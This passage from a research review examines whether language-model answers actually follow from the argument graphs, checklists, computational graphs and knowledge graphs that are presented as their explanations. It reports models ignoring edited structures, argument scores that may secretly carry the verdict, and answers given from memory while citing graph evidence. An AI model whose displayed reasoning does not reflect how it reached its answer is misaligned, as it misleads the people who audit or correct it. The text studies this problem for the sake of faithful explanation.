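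Later work with newer models has found much the same. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tried to predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and Wikipedia deletion discussions from their transcripts. With a neutral base score for the claim, ArgLLM was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent when the language model was asked directly. Han and colleagues also built a system that generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the claim's base score from a second model, which returns probabilities instead of text. This system was right 78.4 per cent of the time, or 74.8 per cent with a neutral base score. The second model alone, without any arguments, was right 77.0 per cent of the time.

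The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. Where its confidence was at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. As the formula would suggest, a small change is enough to move a claim that starts near 0.5 to the other side. In one debate, about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the second model gave a probability of 0.385 that the side in favour would win over more of the audience. The graph raised this to 0.526, and the side in favour did win. When Han and colleagues set the weight of two rebuttals to zero, the result dropped to 0.492 and the verdict was wrong. The rebuttals therefore decided the verdict in that case, and anyone with the graph can check this.

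### Contesting a verdict

An argument graph explains a verdict and also lets people dispute it. Freedman and colleagues call this contestability and prove two properties of DF-QuAD. They call an argument "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks and "con" if the number is odd, so an argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is pro. The first property is that raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it. The second is that the same holds for adding a new pro or con argument.

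Suppose the historian keeps the Kepler scores but adds an argument against the attacker, saying that missing records are no evidence against a ban. If the new argument scores 0.80, the old attacker's score falls from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.14. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim's final score then rises from 0.575 to 0.5 + 0.5(0.85 − 0.14) = 0.855. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes an interactive version of the system in which users can add arguments like this. In a real example from StrategyClaim, Freedman and colleagues spotted a fallacy in an argument that Mixtral had written and scored at 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the verdict from "False" to the correct answer, "True".

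A user who objects to a chatbot's reasoning has no such guarantee, and the objection may move the answer in the wrong direction or not at all. The paper's introduction says that editing the graph will have a "measurable effect", but for DF-QuAD the proofs guarantee only that the effect won't be in the wrong direction. If one supporter has a strength of 1, for example, the combined support is 1 however strong the others are, so changing their scores has no effect. Freedman and colleagues do prove a stricter version for quadratic energy, under which the claim's strength must change unless it is already at 1.

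Two practical limits matter more. The edit changes only one graph, so the model may make the same mistake on the next claim. The guarantee also holds when the user is wrong.

With larger graphs, people also need help to see which arguments matter. Yin and colleagues set out three ways to measure an argument's influence: remove it, change its score slightly, or average its contribution over all the smaller graphs it could be added to. For the stripes in the zebra example, these give 0.125, 0.25 and about 0.19, respectively. All three correctly describe the same small graph, but they differ because the effect of stripes depends on whether the plant diet is already there. So even when the graph is an exact record of the computation, a summary of how much the stripes mattered depends on the choice of measure.

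The same difficulty arises when someone makes several edits and wants to know which of them changed the result. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025) distinguish edits that would have been enough on their own from edits whose reversal would restore the old result. In their example of a decision to buy or sell, either adding an argument against selling or raising an existing argument's score is enough to end selling's lead. When both edits are made along with a further attack, withdrawing the new argument restores that lead, but undoing the score change does not.

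### The case for calling the graph faithful

Freedman and colleagues base their case on the analogy that an ArgLLM follows its graph just as a decision tree follows its rules. Nothing comparable makes a model's answer follow from its chain of thought.

When an algorithm computes the answer from an argument graph, the graph passes Madsen and colleagues' test of faithfulness with a tolerance of zero, so long as the interventions are edits to the graph. This is a real advantage, because anyone can work out by hand how a new score will affect the answer, and the system will produce exactly that result.

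The analogy weakens when the intervention changes the claim. An auditor can use a decision tree to find out how it would treat the same applicant with a lower income, because the tree takes income as an input and applies the same rules to everyone. The Kepler graph can't be used to predict what would happen if the claim were about Portugal, because the model would write new arguments and give them new scores. An ArgLLM is more like a decision tree whose inputs a clerk fills in by hand after reading each applicant's whole file, using rules the auditor can't see.

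### Could the model score to suit a verdict?

In a graph of depth 1 with a neutral claim, the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments has the higher score. Suppose the model's training inclines it to treat the Kepler claim as true, and this leads it to score the supporting argument above the attacking one. The rule would then return "True" regardless of the arguments' content. The explanation would still describe the calculation correctly, but the reader would mistake 0.85, a judgement on the claim, for a judgement on the argument about controversy.

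The model can do this, because the scoring prompt includes the claim, but it is harder to establish whether it does. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of producing the base scores. One asked the model for a percentage, as before. The other three had the model write ten samples and measured how far they agreed with one another. Asking for a percentage was the best method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and set-up, and was never significantly worse than the best. The study used small models and ran each experiment only once.

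Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that a model's stated confidence reflects its knowledge. That may be so, but the result would look the same if the model's scores for the arguments depended partly on whether it already rated the claim as true. Their measure of success can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody has labelled the true strength of the arguments, so they judge a scoring method by how often the final verdict is right, and scores that include the model's own answer would do well too.

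One of their results shows how little the arguments may contribute to a verdict. With the Gemma 2 model on TruthfulClaim, argument scores from a method called semantic entropy gave an accuracy of 51.6 per cent when the claim started at 0.5, hardly better than tossing a coin. When the claim started at the model's own confidence instead, accuracy rose to 74.6 per cent, the highest of the four methods in that set-up. A user of that system would see two arguments with scores, and the verdict would follow from them and the claim's base score exactly as the rule says, even though the argument scores on their own were practically useless for telling true claims from false ones.

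Other systems put the model's opinion into the graph just as directly. In *MArgE* (2025), GPT-4o mini labels the claim on a scale from "true" to "false", and a table converts "true" into a base score of 0.95. Under DF-QuAD, attacking arguments would have to outweigh supporting ones by 0.47 to overturn a claim with that base score.

### Training the scores on the verdict

The incentive to choose scores for the verdict they produce is much stronger when the scorer learns from verdicts. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained this way. The claim always starts at 0.5 and can have any number of arguments on either side. A fine-tuned language model reads the claim and an argument and outputs a score, and DF-QuAD combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system answers "True" if that strength is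 at least 2/3, "False" if it is at most 1/3, and "Uncertain" in between. Training adjusts the scorer to bring the final strength closer to 1 when the right answer is true, 0 when it is false and 0.5 when it is uncertain.

Fixing the claim's initial score at 0.5 removes the most obvious way for the model's opinion to affect the verdict, but others remain. On 750 test claims, divided almost equally between the three answers, the system was right 55.5 per cent of the time even when every argument had a score of 0.5, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With equal scores, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote on each side. Three supporters and one attacker give 0.5 + 0.5(0.875 − 0.5) = 0.69, which is enough for "True" regardless of their content. The prompt asks for as many arguments as the model thinks correct, so the count already roughly reflects its opinion.

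Asking the untrained model for scores raised accuracy to 58.5 per cent, and the best trained scorer reached 67.7. The arguments were identical in both cases, so the whole gain came from the scores. But the scores became a worse guide to argument quality. On sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in order of quality, the correlation between the scores and the intended order fell from 0.878 to 0.709.

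Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in their artificial training data may be part of the reason. Another explanation is that the scorer learned to judge the claim and adjust the scores to match. It could have done so because it reads the claim and trains on the answers. A version of the same model that learned to label claims directly, without any arguments, scored 65.9 per cent. The trained scorer also gave more consistent scores to paraphrases of an argument, but this is not necessarily an improvement, since a scorer that ignored the argument and looked only at the claim would be perfectly consistent.

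They also added penalties for scoring arguments in the wrong order and for inconsistency. The correlation rose to 0.921, but accuracy on the 750 claims dropped back to 58.4 per cent. The evidence is mixed on whether making the scores more meaningful makes the verdicts less accurate, because on a second dataset of real-world claims the penalties did not lower accuracy and the trained scorer kept its advantage. A more direct test would be to give the scorer arguments from unrelated claims. If the verdicts stayed correct, the scorer would have to be judging the claim itself rather than the arguments.

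### Leakage through a bottleneck

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict a set of concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. Like ArgLLMs, they are appealing because the answer has to pass through something readable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how the networks often learn to encode extra information about the input in the concept values because this improves accuracy, a problem called leakage. A value of 0.83 for "blue wing" might then reflect both that the wing is blue and that the bird is a jay, so the readable values no longer explain the answer by themselves.

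*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that restricting each concept to 0 or 1 weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Leakage through an argument graph depends even less on fine gradations, since at depth 1 a single comparison between two scores is enough to convey a verdict.

Leakage also affects corrections. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that someone who changes a concept's value may also change whatever else that value encodes. If this applies to the Kepler graph, the historian who lowers 0.85 to 0.40 to correct one argument also unintentionally overrides part of the model's assessment of Kepler. The contestability proofs still hold, because they apply to the numbers regardless of what they mean.

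*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the listed concepts are not enough to determine the answer, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. A partial explanation can still be useful, and human experts often give them too. This is a good reason to let the model's own confidence set the claim's base score, provided that the graph displays it. Two arguments can hardly cover everything relevant to a claim, and a reader who sees "0.71 before any arguments" knows how much of the verdict they leave unexplained. But it does little to justify argument scores that also reflect the model's confidence in the claim, because the reader then can't tell how partial the explanation is.

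An untrained ArgLLM is less exposed to this problem than a concept bottleneck model, because its scores have not been adjusted to produce correct verdicts. The 2026 system is exposed in the same way as a concept bottleneck model. In select-then-predict models, one network picks out a few words and another answers from those words alone. These models have a similar weakness, because the choice of words can itself signal the answer.

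### Other systems with a computed answer

Several other systems that are presented as faithful by construction also leave some of the work to an opaque model. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into a formal program and a separate solver runs it. The solver's steps are exact, but the translation comes from the language model. Entailer (Tafjord and colleagues, 2022) uses an extra trained model to check whether its reasoning steps entail the answer. Freedman and colleagues correctly object that this extra model is opaque and can't guarantee anything, but the model that scores arguments in an ArgLLM is also opaque.

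Creswell and Shanahan's 2022 version of selection-inference does more to prevent leakage. One model selects statements from a text, and another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question. The second model therefore can't steer its conclusion toward a particular answer, although the first still could through its choice of statements.

An ArgLLM's base score combines a judgement of whether an argument is valid with a judgement of how strongly it bears on the claim. Only the second requires knowing the claim, so the claim can't be hidden from a scorer that makes both. Han and colleagues separate the two by giving each argument a validity score and each edge a weight for the strength of the connection, then multiplying them. Merging them again lowered their system's accuracy by 1.7 points. However, their models see the whole task when making both judgements. A scorer that saw only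 the sentence "Kepler's works were once controversial" could judge whether it was true without being influenced by the claim it was supposed to prove.

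## When a model writes a structure and then answers, does it use the structure?

A program calculates an ArgLLM's verdict from its graph. In many other systems, the language model fills in a checklist or writes a query and then states the answer itself. Somov and colleagues tested whether these answers depend on the structures that precede them. They found that models' answers match their own structures much more often than they follow edited ones.

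### How the test works

The researchers chose four tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns the structure into an answer, so each edited structure implies exactly one answer. In RiceChem, the chemistry grading task, the rule adds up the entries marked true. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict of "Supported" or "Refuted". In TabFact, the model writes a query that checks a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python function line by line, recording each variable's value, and then gives the function's output.

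The model first writes a structure M and an answer Y. The researchers change M into an edited version M* and show the model the original input again, with M* inserted as if the model had written it. The text stops just before the answer, so all the model can do is supply a new answer, Y*. Three measures follow:

F_ID = share of cases in which C(M) = Y

F_OOD = share of cases in which C(M*) = Y*

F_Strong = share of cases in which both hold

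ID stands for "in-distribution" and OOD for "out-of-distribution". Edited structures are called out-of-distribution because the model did not produce them. A high F_ID shows that the model is consistent with itself, but the model may not have used the structure.

In one RiceChem case, a student explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric had eight entries worth one point each. Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, marked seven of them true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one entry, on whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionization energy, from true to false. The edited checklist implied a grade of 6, which the model gave. This case counts towards all three measures.

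For a second student, the same model marked four entries true but gave a grade of 6. The correct checklist has two true entries, and when the researchers substituted it, the model changed the grade to 2. This case counts towards F_OOD but not F_ID or F_Strong, because the model's original grade didn't match its original checklist. The paper describes the original checklist as supporting a 6, but by the paper's rule it supports a 4. The model either miscounted or took the 6 from somewhere other than its checklist.

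### What happened when the structure changed

Somov and colleagues ran the test on twelve models from four families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of the models on two of the tasks.

| Model | RiceChem F_ID | RiceChem F_Strong | AVeriTeC F_ID | AVeriTeC F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
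| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

On AVeriTeC, the average F_ID was 0.72 and the average F_Strong was 0.49. So when a verdict matched the checklist to begin with, the model failed to follow the edit about a third of the time. These averages leave out Qwen 3 235B, the largest model, because its accuracy on this task was zero under the most forceful version of the prompt, far worse than guessing between two verdicts. It probably gave most of its answers in a form that the researchers' program couldn't read, which would lower every measure whether or not the model was faithful.

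On rubric grading, the gap was smaller for strong models, at between 0.06 and 0.13 for the three largest. Size alone doesn't explain the results, though, since Qwen 3 4B had nearly the same F_Strong as the 235B model. Self-consistency is also informative on this task. Qwen 3 4B's grades were correct only 33 per cent of the time but matched its own checklists 92 per cent of the time, so the two can't have agreed simply because both were right.

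On CRUXEval, a model's answer and its trace could easily agree because both are right. Qwen 3 235B gave the correct output for 71 per cent of the functions, and its answers matched its own traces 74 per cent of the time. They matched edited traces only about 16 per cent of the time. Qwen 3 8B was worse at predicting outputs, but its answers matched 35 per cent of the edited traces. One would expect this if a model that is good at predicting outputs works from the code and makes little use of the trace.

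The TabFact results are harder to interpret because most of the smaller models couldn't work out the result of their own queries. Qwen 3 8B had an F_ID of only 0.28, so its score had little room to fall when the query changed. Qwen 3 235B scored much higher, with an F_ID of 0.66 and an F_Strong of 0.56.

### Is the model right to ignore the edit?

The first chemistry student had explained the energy relationship correctly, so the edit made the checklist wrong, and a model that kept its grade of 7 would have given the fairer grade. Ignoring an edited Python trace can also lead to the right answer. In the paper's example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the edit changes the intermediate value in the trace from 4 to 7. A model that still answers 8 has ignored the trace but correctly reported what the function returns.

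Somov and colleagues compared counterfactual edits, which introduce an error into a correct structure, with corrections, which replace a wrong structure with the right one. Most models followed counterfactual edits more readily than corrections. The pattern was clearest on rubric grading, weak on AVeriTeC and mixed on TabFact, and they present it as a plot without giving the numbers. If models failed to follow edits because the edits were false, they should have followed corrections more readily, so this explanation does not hold, at least on rubric grading.

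However, the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. A correction is possible only where the model got the structure wrong, and these are likely to be the harder cases. A model that misread a student's answer while filling in the checklist will probably misread it again when grading, so the corrected checklist will conflict with the model's reading of the answer. In both kinds of case, the model may be relying on its own reading of the input over the structure, and that reading is wrong in the cases where the structure was corrected.

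This would not reassure a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist because the model has misread something. If the model relies more on its own reading than on the checklist, it will tend to keep its original answer despite her correction.

A model can be right to ignore a structure and still be unfaithful to it. Answering 8 despite the edited trace may be sensible, but the trace doesn't explain the answer. The model could make the two consistent by pointing out the mistake. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning into the free text of reasoning models, treats "self-correction" as faithful and "silent-correction" as unfaithful. The models in the edited-checklist test couldn't object, because they had to continue straight from the structure to the answer.

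### Stronger instructions

When the input contradicts a model's checklist, it is unclear which one the user wants the model to follow. Somov and colleagues therefore tested prompts that told the model to follow the structure. In one version, they warned that someone might have altered the structure and instructed the model to prioritize it over the input. In an even more forceful version, they described the structure as the ultimate truth and said the model's performance would depend solely on complying with it.

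They conclude that such prompts do little to close the gap. That fairly describes the averages, but some larger models responded strongly on AVeriTeC. With the most forceful prompt, F_Strong rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen 3 32B, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen 3 14B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap for the 32B model shrank from 0.35 to 0.08. That model could evidently already derive a verdict from an edited checklist, but had been giving more weight to the claim or the explanations.

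No such change occurred on CRUXEval, where Qwen 3 235B still followed only 15 per cent of the edited traces under the most forceful prompt. The edit in the example only required the model to multiply 7 by 2, which it could surely do. Some of the other edits may have been harder to carry through, but this result is still the clearest sign in the paper of answers that bypass the structure.

### Handing the last step to a tool

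The researchers also let the model pass its structure to a program that applies the rule. For a checklist, the model writes a call with its list of true and false entries, and the program returns the grade or verdict. With the program, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong almost disappeared. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 on rubric grading because it often failed to copy the list correctly.

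Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that the original failures happened mainly because the models applied the rule badly, not because they bypassed the structure. That inference is weakened by the fact that the tool not only does the calculation but also removes the model's chance to give its own verdict. A model that firmly believed a claim, and would have ignored the checklist when giving a verdict, can still copy the checklist into a tool call when told to. The tool would therefore close the gap whether the model had misapplied the rule or ignored the checklist.

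F_ID already partly controls for computational difficulty, because counting the true entries in an edited checklist is no harder than counting them in the original. Yet Qwen 3 4B got the original right 92 per cent of the time and the edited version right 74 per cent. The prompt results for AVeriTeC are also evidence against a purely computational explanation. That explanation is probably correct for small models on TabFact, though, since they failed on their own queries too.

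With the tool in place, the structure determines the answer, much as an argument graph determines an ArgLLM's verdict, and there is a similar loss of accuracy. On AVeriTeC, the eleven models with comparable figures were right 82 per cent of the time without a checklist, 61 per cent when they wrote a checklist before giving a verdict, and 52 per cent when the tool computed the verdict from the checklist. Across all twelve models, the tool also lowered average accuracy from 49 to 28 per cent on TabFact and from 40 to 30 per cent on CRUXEval, while rubric grading hardly changed. Botched tool calls explain some of these drops. But a verdict that faithfully follows a checklist can't be better than the checklist, and these models were often more accurate without a checklist.

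The drop from 82 to 61 per cent also suggests that the checklist affects the model's verdicts, since asking for it changed many of them, mostly for the worse. This fits the paper's description of intermediate structures as "influential context". The structure influences the verdict along with everything else in the context, but nobody can predict by how much.

### Preference training

The researchers tried to close the gap in two of the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. On rubric grading, DPO raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.73 for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

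On AVeriTeC, the training made no useful difference to either. After training, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were 92 per cent accurate and matched its own checklists 93 per cent of the time, but its F_Strong was 0.29, compared with 0.31 before. The model ignored most edits to its checklists, although its accuracy and self-consistency alone would suggest that the checklists were an excellent guide to its verdicts.

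### What about reasoning models?

All twelve models have open weights and date from 2024 and 2025. The test requires inserting text as though the model had written it, which most commercial providers don't allow. The researchers also switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering, to compare it with the other families. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the reasoning models that people now use for difficult work.

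With room to think between the structure and the answer, a strong reasoning model could apply the rule more carefully, or it could recheck the input and overrule the structure. Nobody seems to have published the edited-checklist test for such models. The closest experiments change free text. For example, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places a hint at the start of a model's reasoning. Free text usually has no fixed rule that determines what the new answer should be.

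In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), models write a "preplan" before the plan and solution to a mathematics problem. When the researchers replaced it with a preplan from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 97.2 to 46.8 per cent, taking the majority answer from sixteen attempts. An empty placeholder reduced it only to 94.2 per cent, so the drop came from the content of the wrong preplan and not from the interruption. The paper concludes that the model uses its preplan. The preplan certainly has an influence, but the model still solved nearly half the problems after reading the wrong one. This is a looser kind of dependence than F_Strong measures, because any effect on the answer counts, not just a change to a particular new answer.

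### Training a model to write graphs that run

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's answers depend on the structures it writes, a developer could reward the model for that dependence. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) tried this with computational graphs in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Somov also co-wrote this paper, which uses the same three measures.

In one of their examples, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The graph for this problem has nodes for the numbers given, a node that calculates the 24 clips sold in May, and a node that adds the two months to get 72. Each operation lists the nodes it takes as inputs, so a program can run the graph from start to finish. In the faithfulness experiments, the model also states an answer after writing the graph. Anyone can then compare the model's stated answer with the one the program computes.

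In the first of two training stages, the researchers fine-tuned four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on problems paired with correct graphs. GPT-4o had written the graphs for the arithmetic problems, and the researchers ran each one to check that it gave the right answer. They also required the last node to be an operation, because otherwise a graph could contain the answer as a constant that didn't depend on the other nodes.

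The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem, a program scored them, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. An attempt earned points for a valid graph, for a graph with a correct result, and for including the reference graph's intermediate values. The stated answer earned 3 points if it was correct and another 3 if it matched the result of the model's own graph, and lost half a point for each condition it didn't meet.

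If the model has written a wrong graph, the two rewards for its answer add up to 2.5 whether it follows the graph to a wrong answer or ignores the graph and answers correctly. Only a correct graph lets it collect all 6 points, so training encourages correct graphs but doesn't favor following or ignoring a wrong one.

### Did the answers come to depend on the graphs?

Reinforcement learning raised the four models' average F_Strong on three datasets. The average rose from 21.4 to 40.2 per cent on MATH (high-school competition problems), from 44.0 to 48.2 per cent on iGSM (computer-generated arithmetic problems), and from 49.4 to 52.4 per cent on ProofWriter (proving statements true or false). Models that saw only a couple of examples in the prompt had scored about 2 per cent on MATH and iGSM, so most of the improvement on iGSM came from the fine-tuning stage.

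Senatorov and colleagues conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning. The separate figures for F_ID and F_OOD are less favourable. The table shows them, in per cent, for two of the models.

| Model and dataset | Stage | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | fine-tuning only | 35 | 45 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | with reinforcement learning | 88 | 47 | 42 |
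| Qwen3 4B, MATH | fine-tuning only | 54 | 52 | 30 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | with reinforcement learning | 69 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, iGSM | fine-tuning only | 77 | 67 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, iGSM | with reinforcement learning | 98 | 66 | 50 |
| Qwen3 4B, iGSM | fine-tuning only | 87 | 60 | 48 |
| Qwen3 4B, iGSM | with reinforcement learning | 90 | 65 | 48 |

Almost all the improvement on MATH is in F_ID, which measures whether the stated answer agrees with the model's own graph. The researchers rewarded this agreement directly. F_OOD, which measures whether the answer follows an edited graph, rose by only two points for each model. F_Strong went up because it requires both.

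The percentages also appear inconsistent. Llama's iGSM answers matched 98 per cent of its own graphs and 66 per cent of the edited ones. On the same set of problems, its answers would have to match both graphs in at least 64 per cent of cases, but the reported F_Strong is 50. The measures were presumably taken over different sets of problems, so small differences between them mean little.

The paper's other measure compares how often the graphs and the stated answers are correct. On MATH, the average gap between the two shrank from 25.2 points with prompting alone to 0.4 after reinforcement learning. Two sets of answers can be equally accurate but right about different problems, so a small gap doesn't mean that the graphs and stated answers match. Qwen3 4B's graphs were correct 29.4 per cent of the time and its stated answers 29.8 per cent, but almost a third of its answers didn't match its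 graphs.

More troublingly, the gap closed largely because the model stopped using a better way of finding the answer. With prompting alone, Qwen3 4B wrote correct graphs for only 14 per cent of the MATH problems but gave the right answer to 89 per cent, so it was plainly not getting its answers from the graphs. After both stages of training, its answers were right about 30 per cent of the time, much like its graphs.

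Senatorov and colleagues suggest that other methods score highly on MATH partly because the models remember the problems, since their checks indicate that the models had seen many of them in earlier training. Graphs did improve accuracy on some other tasks. On ProofWriter, models trained to write graphs scored 61 per cent under a strict standard that also covered the proof, compared with 48 per cent for models fine-tuned on ordinary written reasoning. The method works best on problems that are naturally solved with a graph. Competition problems like those in MATH often need an insight that is hard to express as a sequence of additions and divisions.

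### The case of the redefined operators

The researchers worried that models might also remember the answers to GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. So they built a variant called GSM8K+, which keeps the problems and their graphs but redefines +, −, × and ÷ in the prompt for each problem. For instance, if + means "add, then subtract 2" and the other symbols keep their usual meaning, the answer to Natalia's problem is 70 instead of 72.

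After training, Qwen3 4B wrote graphs that gave the correct result for 44.29 per cent of the problems when a program ran them under the new definitions. Its stated answers were correct for 0.20 per cent, and 42.0 per cent of those stated answers matched the original GSM8K answers. In Natalia's case, the model would write a graph that yields 70 and then state 72.

F_Strong on GSM8K+ was zero for all four models, before and after reinforcement learning. The reward for matching the graph had no visible effect, possibly because there were almost no matches to reinforce. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 4B's answers matched its graphs only 0.58 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about one problem in eleven would produce a match in a group of sixteen attempts.

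Senatorov and colleagues believe that the model built the graph and then recited a memorized answer. Their evidence is a memorization test, which flags a problem if the model assigns the problem's text a lower probability after seeing another problem from the same collection. The test flagged 28.2 per cent of the original GSM8K problems for Qwen3 4B, compared with 1.3 per cent for an older model that could not have seen them. This makes memory a plausible source, but doesn't show that these particular answers came from memory.

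The model could also have read its own graph and done ordinary arithmetic. Natalia's graph still contains 48, a division and an addition, which give 72 if + has its usual meaning. If so, the stated answer should match the original whenever the graph is right, which would put the rate close to 44 per cent, and the observed rate was 42.0. Applying unfamiliar operators repeatedly without writing out the steps is also very hard for these models. When the researchers trained them to give only an answer to GSM8K+ problems, all four scored zero.

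The two explanations have opposite implications for faithfulness. A memorized answer would not depend on the graph at all, whereas an answer reached by ordinary arithmetic on the graph would depend on it closely, with the wrong rule as the model's only error. F_Strong is zero either way, because only the result under the new definitions counts.

Editing the graph could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose someone changes the 48 in Natalia's graph to 60. A model that follows the graph and the new definition of + should answer 88, one that does ordinary arithmetic on the graph should answer 90, and one that relies on memory should still answer 72. Senatorov and colleagues edited the graphs but report only how often the answer matched the one given by the edited graph and the new definition.

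Whichever explanation is correct, the GSM8K+ results are hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that the trained models tend to derive their answers from their graphs. Even on the three datasets where training helped, the average F_Strong was between 40 and 52 per cent. A developer who wants the answer to come from the graph can discard the model's stated answer and run the graph instead. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K+, this would raise accuracy from 0.20 per cent to 44.29 per cent.

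## Do answers given with a knowledge graph come from the graph?

If a model writes a graph and the answer is computed by running it, the answer depends on the graph, but the model may have made mistakes in writing it. A knowledge graph comes from outside the model, so people can check its facts and correct them. For example, a system that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France can show the triple (France, capital, Paris). But language models can answer this question without the graph, so the system could have shown the triple without using it.

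### Three ways to connect a model to a graph

The oldest of the three designs uses a graph neural network, which gives each node in a graph some numbers and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of its neighbours. For each answer option in a multiple-choice question, the system collects the entities that the question and the option mention, along with the edges between them. The graph neural network turns this small graph into a vector, and a language model turns the text of the question and option into another. A classifier uses both vectors to score the option, and the system picks the option with the highest score. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes how some of these systems weight the paths in the graph by attention, so that the path with the most weight can serve as the explanation.

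In the second design, a language model reads triples or paths in its prompt. In Reasoning on Graphs, which *STEM* (2026) summarizes, the model first plans a route. The system then retrieves chains of facts that fit the plan, and the model answers from them. Think-on-Graph searches one step at a time, starting from an entity in the question. At each step, the model rates how promising the edges are, and the system keeps the best few partial paths and extends them. Once the model rates the paths as sufficient, it writes the answer.

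Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, show how such a search can produce an answer that doesn't come entirely from the graph. In their example, the question is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners, and a search that keeps only three drops the other 94. The model may then decide from memory which directors are American and wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. The path from the Oscar to Hooper would exist in the graph, but it would not include his nationality.

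In the third design, graph-constrained reasoning, the model writes a path while a program blocks every token that would not continue some path in the graph. A second language model usually reads several of these paths and gives the final answer.

### Supported by the graph or caused by it?

Researchers in this field often call an answer faithful when the graph supports it. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) describes the difficulty with faithfulness as the chance that the retrieved context may not entail the answer. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) describes work on faithful generation as the study of whether content can be traced to evidence. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, scores "evidence faithfulness" as the share of a model's cited triples that match triples in its prompt. A model that recalled "Paris" and then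 found a supporting triple in its prompt to cite would meet all three standards.

A cited triple is useful because a reader can check it whatever produced the answer, but it doesn't establish that the graph caused the answer. *OntoKG-EQ* reports a finding by Ahmad and Khan that removing graph retrieval did not reduce a system's word-overlap accuracy, but left its answers without traceable evidence. So the graph had supplied the citations without improving the answers, at least by that rough measure.

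Putting a false fact in the graph can help test whether an answer comes from it. Suppose the question is which river runs through the capital of France, and the graph contains (France, capital, Paris), (Paris, river, Seine) and (Toulouse, river, Garonne). The first triple is then changed to (France, capital, Toulouse).

| How the model answers | Original graph | France's capital changed to Toulouse |
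|---|---|---|
| Reads both facts from the graph | Seine | Garonne |
| Recalls the whole answer | Seine | Seine |
| Reads the capital, recalls the river | Seine | Garonne |

With the original graph, all three models give the same answer and can cite the same path. Putting a false capital in the graph shows which model relies on memory. Telling the other two apart would require a second edit, such as putting Toulouse on the Loire. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) deliberately sets the task in the last row, where a model has to use a false relation from its prompt and recall a second relation from memory.

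As with edited checklists, a model that still answers "Seine" may have read the false triple and rejected it as a mistake. If it answers "Garonne", it follows the graph over its memory when the two conflict, but normally they agree and either would be enough to produce "Seine". Deleting the capital triple tests whether the model needs the graph. If it answers "Garonne" after the false edit but "Seine" after the deletion, it uses the graph when it can but doesn't need it. It would then be misleading to present the path as the reason for the original answer without adding that the model would have given the same answer anyway.

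### Scrambled graphs in older systems

Raman and colleagues tested the first design by changing the whole graph. They trained each system with the original graph, froze the system, and then distorted every edge in one of four ways: swapping relations between pairs of edges, replacing each relation with the least plausible one available, reattaching edges to different entities, or deleting all but ten edges.

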